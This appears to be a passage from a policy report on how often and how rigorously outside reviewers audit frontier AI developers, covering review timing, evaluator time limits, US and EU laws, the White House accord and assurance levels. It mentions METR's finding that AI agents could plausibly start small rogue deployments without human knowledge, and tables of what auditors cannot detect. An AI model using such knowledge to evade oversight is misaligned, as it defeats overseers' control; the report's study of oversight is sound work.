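That assumes the company hears quickly. METR's pilot covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after the period ended. If Larkfield's half-yearly reviewer took as long after 30 June, the report would arrive on 2 September, just after the second model went into use. Checking one company's test dates should be much faster than assessing four companies, but a reviewer who finds an open gap should still tell the company at once instead of waiting for the final report.

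Regular dates also encourage what Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior", in which employees temporarily change their habits when they expect a review. If Larkfield's staff were careful only for the two weeks before and after each visit, an annual review would lead to one careful month a year and quarterly reviews would lead to four. A reviewer who reads records from the whole period is harder to mislead this way than one who watches a walkthrough. Unannounced inspections also help, though Brundage and colleagues include regular ones only at their highest assurance level, AAL-4. A company can also exploit a fixed date by putting a risky model into use just after the reviewer leaves, so that almost a full interval passes before the next review.

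### After set events

An event-based review takes place after a trigger that the company and reviewer agree on in advance. Whether such a review could have helped at Larkfield depends on which trigger they chose.

| Trigger | Effect on Larkfield's two late tests |
|---|---|
| Start or end of a training run | Probably none, because the tests come later |
| Before each internal deployment | Could prevent both |
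| Before each public release | Finds them only if the reviewer looks back at internal use |
| After an incident | None, because no incident followed |

A reviewer checking before the February deployment would have seen that the testing ticket was still open. Larkfield would then have had to wait until 6 March, a delay of about a week. Checking the dates takes half a day per model, or 10 working days a year for all 20 models. A full technical review would take 20 working days per model, or 400 for all 20, which is more than one person can do in a year.

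Reviews before public release would cover only 8 models. Larkfield never released the two late models, so a reviewer who examined only the model awaiting release would miss both. A reviewer who also asked for the dates of every model used since the last review would find each lapse during the review before the next release.

Other events can make an earlier finding unreliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists three kinds of change that call for new testing. A model may beat the previous best on general capability benchmarks during training or deployment. The developer may alter a released system, for example by adding web search, accepting longer inputs or letting customers fine-tune it. Or someone outside the company may find a new way to draw out a model's abilities or get round its safeguards, which a reviewer who only watches the developer's release calendar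 will miss.

Homewood and colleagues see one advantage in event-based reviews. If staff are more careful when a review is near, the extra care is useful just before a release. But problems can grow undetected when triggers are far apart, and a company with many models may find the reviews burdensome.

The company can also avoid a trigger by calling a major new model a "minor update" or a release a "limited preview". The same problem can arise even when the company isn't trying to evade review. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that only selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1, while Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but blocks more kinds of work, was generally available. A rule covering "public releases" might therefore apply to Fable but not to Mythos, the less restricted version. A trigger based on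 the first use by anyone outside the testing team would cover both.

### Continuous monitoring

In continuous monitoring, software checks the company's systems and alerts the reviewer to anything unusual. At Larkfield it could compare access tickets with testing tickets every night. Staff closed the February access ticket on the 27th, so an alert could have gone out that night, a day before anyone used the model. The same software could also block access while a testing ticket is open. Larkfield would do better to install that block and let the reviewer monitor whether it stays on.

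Monitoring is most useful for things that change after a review ends, such as a filter's settings or the way people use a chatbot. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that pre-release testing happens only periodically, while users and attackers keep changing their behaviour. It cites a CrowdStrike report that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. It also points to harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which build up over months of conversation and which no pre-release test could detect.

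Software will miss anything that leaves no data in the systems it monitors. If a Larkfield team leader had granted access by chat message, the nightly comparison would not have detected it. Software also cannot be used to assess whether the biology test is a good one.

Someone must also pay for the software and read its alerts. If important changes are rare, most alerts may be false. An engineer who knows the threshold can avoid triggering an alert by splitting a large change into many small ones.

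Brundage and colleagues expect only a little monitoring at AAL-2, where auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. They reserve extensive monitoring for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

### How quickly findings go out of date

Brundage and colleagues want the parts of a company that change faster to be reviewed more often. They suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for governance, safety culture, release gates, incident response and security. Training runs, releases and incidents would each prompt a review, and automated monitoring would cover model behaviour, settings and patterns of use. They say the timing should also depend on the size of the risk and the level of assurance.

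A simple model shows why one interval does not suit everything. If important changes happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has happened after *t* years is:

e^(−rt)

Suppose Larkfield makes an important change to its approval process once every two years on average, so *r* is 0.5. A finding about that process has a 78% chance of still holding after six months and a 61% chance after a year. If the chatbot's filters change in an important way once a month on average, *r* is 12, and a finding about them has a 37% chance of still holding after one month. Someone would have to check the filters every week to keep that chance near 80%. These rates are invented, and real changes often cluster around a release, but an annual review would give readers much more reason to trust the finding about the approval process than the one about the filters.

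Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, a finding would lapse when its assumptions no longer held, even if the next review was months away. The certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define which changes are large enough to require a new review. If Larkfield's reviewer approved the chatbot in March on the assumption that its strict filter would stay on, the approval would lapse in April when the engineer loosened the filter.

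Other industries already do something similar. A company with an information security certificate has to keep its controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

AI companies change their systems much more often, and some changes in a model's behaviour are gradual. If every small update cancelled the certificate, it would rarely be valid and readers would stop paying attention to it. If only large updates counted, Larkfield could replace most of a model through a series of small ones. Measuring the total change since the last review could address both problems. The certificate also needs a fixed expiry date, because some assumptions fail without anyone noticing and others are overturned by discoveries outside the company.

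METR's pilot report shows how a reviewer can warn readers about this. It found that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. METR also expected the achievable robustness to increase substantially in the coming months, so the finding about robustness may be out of date by December. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October.

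### Twelve months or faster

Homewood and colleagues recommend a review every 12 months for both their "more ambitious" and their "comprehensive" programmes. They argue that annual reviews may be best even for a company that cares more about continuous compliance than about cost, because extra reviews might not be worth the added cost. They do not estimate the cost or the benefit of extra reviews.

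The disagreement with Brundage and colleagues is narrow and concerns whether a company needs anything between its annual compliance reviews. The two papers share several authors, including Brundage and Homewood, but differ in scope. The earlier paper covers only whether a company follows its framework, which reviewers can often establish from old records. The later paper also covers whether systems are safe, and a reviewer in December cannot test the filters that were running in February.

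In its policy, Anthropic promises an outside review of its procedures about once a year. For example, a review could take place on 31 December 2026 and cover that whole year.

| Date | Event | Wait until the review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Release of Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 11 months |
| 29 April | Version 3.2 of the policy | 8 months |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 of the policy | Nearly 6 months |
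| Early September | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | About 4 months |
| 22 September | Release of Claude Opus 5.5 | Just over 3 months |

The list leaves out some releases, including Claude Opus 5, but it still shows a problem with annual reviews. If Anthropic had skipped a required step before releasing Opus 4.6, an annual reviewer would have found out only after the company had released at least three newer models, perhaps with the same step missing. The reviewer could still work out what happened if the records survived.

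Brundage and colleagues' approach would have prompted a review at each release, but the September dates would have made this difficult. A 20-working-day review before Opus 5.5 would have had to begin in late August, before Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out. Few outside organisations could have staffed two such reviews at once.

Governance can also change quickly. Anthropic's policy went through four numbered revisions between late February and early July. Some may have been minor, but a reviewer could not assume that a finding about version 3.0 still applied to version 3.4. The belief that policies seldom change is therefore a poor reason to review them annually.

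For a developer like this, an annual review of the whole compliance record is a sound minimum, unless a law requires more frequent reviews. It should come with a half-day check of dates and approvals before each model's first use, and a notice whenever a change invalidates an earlier finding. Homewood and colleagues' concern about cost applies much more strongly to full reviews than to these short checks. Reviewers could then concentrate long technical reviews on models that are much more capable than earlier ones.

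### Before or after a decision

A pre-release review can prevent a mistake only if the company has agreed to wait for the report. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, and Apollo had no power to delay the launch.

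Reviewers come under pressure when a company agrees to wait for their review before launching. If Larkfield has announced a launch for Monday and the reviewer wants another week to rerun a test, everyone at the company will know that the reviewer is causing the delay. A reviewer who hopes to return next year may accept the existing result. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist reviews that could delay a release. They also warn that a company that has promised not to proceed until it complies may rush an inadequate fix.

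The model can also change during the review. Charnock and colleagues point out that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one the company releases. The reviewer should therefore repeat a short set of tests on the final version and state which results come from earlier versions.

After a release, reviewers can take more time and use evidence from real customers. METR used such evidence to criticise Anthropic's survey on automated research, but published its criticism on 8 May, 92 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the criticism could improve only later decisions.

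Governments face the same trade-off. According to Ticong, people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. UK AISI's earlier tests had led Anthropic to change its defences. A test after release could still lead to changes, but customers would already be using the model. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI disclosed whether UK AISI would get access later.

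The case for reviewing in advance is strongest when the company cannot reverse its decision, as when it publishes a model's weights. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can later withdraw it or tighten its filters, although some harm may already have occurred. The first internal use of a much more capable model also deserves a prior review, because the model might help to write code or train its successor before the next review. For a small update to a well-understood chatbot, a review within a few weeks of release may be enough.

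### How long outside evaluators have had

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that evaluations of substantially new systems often need that long. Developers have usually given evaluators much less time.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing timelines disclosed in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

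| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
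| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Some of these figures give the length of the work and others the length of access. For Opus 4.5, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of attacks on the model. Developers also gave many evaluators access without disclosing how long it lasted, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

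GPT-5 came closest to the European figure. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August, but METR's evaluation lasted three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access continued until launch day. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access one developer gave any outside tester before a release was more than two weeks and at most three.

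The table does not show that evaluators are getting more time. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20-day benchmark. A year earlier, METR had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evaluators and their tasks differ, so this is weak evidence that evaluation time has declined.

Lack of time limits what evaluators can conclude. Charnock and colleagues explain that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. If a short evaluation finds a dangerous ability, that finding is still valid and useful, but readers learn much less if it finds nothing.

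The company also needs time to act on the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment, and treats a few hours or days as a sign of haste. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results for GPT-5 six days before release. UK AISI began eight days of testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November, which left about four days, including a weekend, before the release on 24 November. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Evaluators may have shared findings during testing, but if UK AISI had found a serious problem on its last day with Opus 4.5, Anthropic would have had very little time to fix it without postponing the release.

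## What laws, bills and the White House accord require

Outside testing of developers' models in 2025 and 2026 was voluntary, and the developers largely decided how long it lasted. A law can make a review compulsory, but the review's value still depends on which companies are covered, what the reviewer examines, what evidence they can demand, how they judge that evidence, and when the review happens.

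The main legal and voluntary instruments differ greatly on these questions. The instrument in the last row of the table applies to online platforms rather than AI developers, but it is the closest working precedent.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What outsiders examine | Evidence they can demand | Standard | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law's main section, including the developer's own framework | "All materials reasonably necessary"; interviews and model access not mentioned | "Substantially complied"; no level of assurance | Yearly from 2028; no deadline for the report |
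| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (laws) | Broadly the same companies | No outside audit required | None | None | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Commission powers (law) | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Compliance and large-scale risks | Documents and access to the model, including source code | The Act's legal duties | When the Commission decides, since August 2026 |
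| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that sign it | The model's large-scale risks | "Adequate" access for evaluators | No overall verdict | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Nothing specified | "Operating as intended" | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no report date |
| EU Digital Services Act (law) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Compliance with the Act's duties | Relevant data, access to premises, answers to questions | Reasonable assurance, with three possible verdicts | At least yearly |

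### What an Illinois auditor will examine

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

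The Illinois Act limits the audit to Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, public reports and false statements, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a favourable report to a developer that failed to report an incident that year, though the developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents.

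This is mainly a compliance review, because the company writes most of the standard. Its framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and the risks of internal use, but the Act sets no maximum for thresholds or minimum strength for safeguards. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Larkfield, the fictional developer that tested two internal models late, could still loosen its sign-off rule under this law, but it would have to do so publicly.

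If Larkfield is large enough for the Act to apply, the audit would extend to its internal models, including the two tested late. But the 10²⁶ threshold also applies to each model, counting both its original training and later fine-tuning. If one of those two models was a small research model below the threshold, the legally required framework would not have to cover it.

The auditor must state whether Larkfield "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The Illinois General Assembly defined neither term. One auditor might find substantial compliance because staff followed the rule for 18 of 20 models, while another might not, because the same fault occurred twice. Readers of either report would learn about the late tests if the auditor considered them material. How the auditor interprets "material" may therefore affect the public more than the overall verdict does.

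The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. This requirement should lead the auditor to ask why Larkfield's officer could approve a model on a team leader's word, but it does not specify how much evidence to collect. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing, but AI safety has no equivalent standards. The Act also does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance.

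### Evidence and readers under the Illinois law

An Illinois auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Larkfield's tickets, test logs and approval emails clearly count as materials, so its auditor should be able to work out when both lapses happened.

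It is less clear whether a model or an interview with an engineer counts as material. The Act does not mention interviews or testing, and it provides no procedure for settling disputes over what is necessary. If a developer refused a request, the auditor could describe the refusal in the report, which must explain the method and the kind of information reviewed. The state could also argue that an audit without essential evidence was not an independent audit. A court might agree, but probably only after the auditor had finished the work.

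The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for managing serious safety incidents when they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, a manager or certain colleagues, but not when they report it to an outside auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about a late test might be protected under another law, but this one does not assure employees that they can safely answer an auditor's questions frankly.

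The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state agency and the attorney general also receive redacted copies. The Act requires the company to keep the full report but gives neither office a clear right to demand it, so they cannot easily tell whether a redaction was justified.

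The timing requirements are also looser than "annual audit" suggests. A company must hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. No provision sets a deadline for the report or defines the period it must cover. If Larkfield hired its first auditor in December 2028 and received the report in June 2029, the public might not learn of a lapse from February 2028 until July 2029. The attorney general could object to this schedule, but would have to base the objection on the word "annually".

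### Who chooses and pays the auditor in Illinois

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably disqualify an auditor, but a commercial partnership, such as Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, might not. The Act also does not limit how many years the same auditor can serve, or require a waiting period before the auditor takes other work from the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period whether the audit or the other work comes first.

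A company that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest. Companies are likely to worry more about the published finding than the fine. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers could run a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also show auditors how much the word "materials" covers.

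### California and New York

Illinois copied much of its frontier AI law from California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither requires an outside audit.

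Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois's law uses similar categories. None of the three state laws requires an outside review in response to an incident, so independent reviewers would not be entitled to investigate even the incidents that developers must report.

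SB 813, another Californian proposal from 2025, would in its original form have let the state attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Participation was voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This defence would have been a stronger incentive to take part than good publicity, but it would also have made wrongful approvals more harmful, because victims could have found it harder to sue. The licensed bodies would have proposed much of the standard, so the quality of certification would have depended on how strictly the state supervised them.

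AB 1405 would have set rules for AI auditors' conduct, required them to register with the state and created a way to report misconduct. It would not have required developers to commission audits. Neither proposal was law when Illinois acted. AB 1405 would complement a law like Illinois's, which requires a competent auditor but lets the developer decide who is competent.

### The European Commission's power to test a model

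The EU's AI Act lets a public authority, the European Commission, examine a model without the developer's consent. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough to establish whether a company complied, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

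For such an evaluation, the Commission can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is much stronger than the right to "materials" in Illinois, but the Act sets no schedule for using it, so the Commission may test one developer twice in a year and another never. The Act also applies most of these duties to models that a company places on the EU market, so a model used only by the developer's own staff may fall outside them.

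The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Meta announced it would not sign. Under the Code, outsiders test models, but the company itself assesses each year whether it has followed its framework. The Illinois law, by contrast, requires outsiders to check the framework but not to test anything.

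Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that no law required third-party evaluations. This overlooks the compliance audits due in Illinois, but he is right that no American law guarantees outsiders time to test a model. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. An American developer that has not signed the Code can offer this little time without breaking any rule.

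### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace much of what the states have done. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill's full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

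According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government could issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Penalties would be up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times Illinois's maximum for an entire first violation. An outside reviewer's warning would matter much more if an official could quickly respond with an emergency order.

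But the bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in this area. Illinois passed its audit requirement before the bill was introduced, but the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028. If it counts as "new", the bill could prevent the first compulsory audits.

The Illinois agency can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of the state Act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A weaker federal audit would not satisfy Illinois law unless Congress overrode it.

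### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord sets out four layers of protection, starting with each company's internal controls. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

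The outside assessment covers whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The standard is therefore whatever the company intended. If Larkfield had intended to test only its public models, its controls would have operated as intended all year. The quoted passages do not give the auditor a right to particular records, staff or models, or require anyone to publish the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document establishes no common auditor or single method of testing.

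The words "auditor or evaluator" also cover very different kinds of work. A company might hire an accounting firm to trace approvals through its records, or a research group to attack one model for a week. Either could satisfy the accord, though one would not be a substitute for the other.

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the six companies added some dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance with the accord. An auditor hired on time could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. That need not be a problem if the auditor uses January to criticise the draft standards, but an assessment finished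 that month would have little to measure the company against.

The accord's main advantage is speed. The six companies should each have an outside auditor a year before Illinois requires one, and the signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later. But no one can enforce the accord, and it does not cover developers that did not sign.

### How the Digital Services Act audits work

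For several years, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as harm to children and to elections, and to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can inspect relevant data and premises and question the company orally or in writing, and the company must not obstruct the work.

The independence rules are also more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited subjects in the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

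A supplementary regulation requires reasonable assurance and defines the verdicts. For each duty, the auditor concludes one of three things:

- **Positive** means that the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments** means that it complied, but the auditor suggests minor improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform used.
- **Negative** means that it did not comply.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative. A platform with 40 duties and an independent 95% chance of satisfying each one would avoid a negative opinion only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). A platform that filed one report late would receive the same overall opinion as one that ignored half the law, so readers need the conclusions on individual duties.

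Larkfield would probably get a negative opinion under this rule, but an auditor could find it substantially compliant under the Illinois Act for the same conduct. Illinois auditors could avoid much of this problem by publishing a conclusion for each requirement as well as an overall verdict.

Under the DSA, a platform that receives any audit opinion other than "positive" has one month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. Illinois auditors must also make recommendations where applicable, but the developer has no duty to respond to them. Under the DSA, the Commission receives the full audit report even when the public version is redacted, and it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

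### What the first audits showed about undefined standards

The first round of DSA reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors gave several major platforms negative opinions, which shows they were willing to report failures by the companies that had chosen and paid them. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which is understandable but left gaps on some of the questions that mattered most to the public.

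The DSA caused a deeper difficulty by requiring "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks without specifying what would be enough. An auditor can check that a platform published its risk assessment by a certain date, but has no agreed measure of how much a change to a recommendation algorithm should reduce harm to teenagers. The platform supplies its own benchmarks before the audit begins. The auditor can criticise them, but a positive conclusion may still rest partly on a standard the platform wrote.

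In *Taming the Few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned of another weakness while the law was still a draft. Only a few very large companies would buy these audits, so an auditor that lost one client could lose much of its market. The negative opinions suggest that auditors can still criticise their clients despite this dependence, but these opinions cannot show how many problems a less dependent auditor would have found.

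### How far the precedent applies to AI developers

Frontier AI also has a small number of wealthy customers for audits and even fewer experienced auditors, so the concern about dependence is at least as strong. Vague duties are also a problem, and possibly a worse one, because European legislators wrote the duties that platforms must meet, while an AI developer in Illinois will write much of its own framework.

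Large technology companies have opened their data and premises to outside auditors for several years because the law requires it, so a developer cannot plausibly claim that such access is unworkable in principle. Model weights may be more dangerous to leak than most of what a platform holds. That risk justifies tighter security, but it does not justify refusing to share test dates or allow interviews.

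The comparison is weakest for internal deployment. Millions of people use an audited platform every day, and journalists and researchers can collect their own evidence about what it shows them, so someone else has a reasonable chance of noticing if an auditor wrongly clears it. Hardly anyone outside Larkfield could contradict an auditor who wrongly cleared its 12 internal models. A law on AI audits therefore needs to give auditors stronger rights to evidence than the DSA does, but the Illinois Act, whose scope allows for internal models, gives them weaker ones.

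## Minimal, intermediate and comprehensive review programmes

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, but the accord does not settle how demanding the audit must be. Homewood and colleagues describe three programmes a developer could choose from, which they call minimalist, "more ambitious" (the intermediate one) and comprehensive.

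| | Minimal | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| Assessment | Grade the framework's own sentences | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
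| Disclosure | Announce that the review took place | Publish the overall result; share a summary report privately | Publish the summary report; share detailed results privately |
| Response to failures | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

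The private reports would go to business customers, industry bodies and government. A company might delay actions such as training a model, using it internally, releasing it to the public or publishing its weights. The company decides before the review which actions it would delay and which areas count as key.

Even under the comprehensive programme, the company may withhold evidence that it considers especially sensitive or costly to provide. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that it could delay work only in response to findings it agrees with. Larkfield could then dispute a finding about its late tests and deploy its next model on schedule. It would be safer to treat a disputed finding as valid until the board or an arbitrator decides otherwise.

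### Why some choices depend on others

A company can mix options from different programmes, but some combinations do not work. An organisation chart can show that Larkfield has an officer who approves models, but not whether the officer approved a particular model before staff used it. A reviewer who sees only charts, minutes and signed statements therefore cannot test controls, and could only record the company's own answers. Homewood and colleagues add that an evaluation firm would contribute little to such a review, because accountants can read board minutes without help. A company also gains little by opening its models to a reviewer who does not know how to test them.

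The timing of a review limits what a promise to delay a release can achieve. If Larkfield schedules its review for the month after a release, a promise to delay that release has no effect because the release has already happened. Under an annual programme, the promise affects only what the company does after the report arrives.

A company's long-term plans should also influence its first review. Homewood and colleagues recommend that a company that eventually wants detailed controls start with a short list, which it can extend each year. They think leading developers could manage either the minimal or the intermediate programme for their first review.

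### Types of reviewer

Homewood and colleagues rate six types of reviewer on five criteria, three of which appear here.

| Type | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms, such as BABL AI | Medium | Medium | Low |
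| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

AI audit firms are possible reviewers, but most of their clients use AI in their own products and do not build frontier models. Law firms know how to run internal investigations. Legal privilege may protect what they learn, but it could also help a company withhold an unwelcome finding.

No type rates high on all three criteria, so the intermediate and comprehensive programmes combine several. The company can contract with each firm separately, hire a consortium, or hire one lead firm that subcontracts to the others. Separate contracts can leave gaps. At Larkfield, the accountants and the evaluators might each assume that checking the test dates was the other's job. A lead firm that signs the whole report has a reason to find out who checked them.

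### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues instead start by asking how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Each of their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) includes the access of the level before it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Main methods | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; organisation chart; signed statements | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks; interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
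| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests; heavier attacks; comparing policy with practice | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; the right to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen; accounting for computing power | Several million dollars a year |
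| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice | Unannounced inspections; several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

They also set out what auditors at each level can and cannot detect.

| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
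| AAL-2 | Careless work; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

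At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Even at AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

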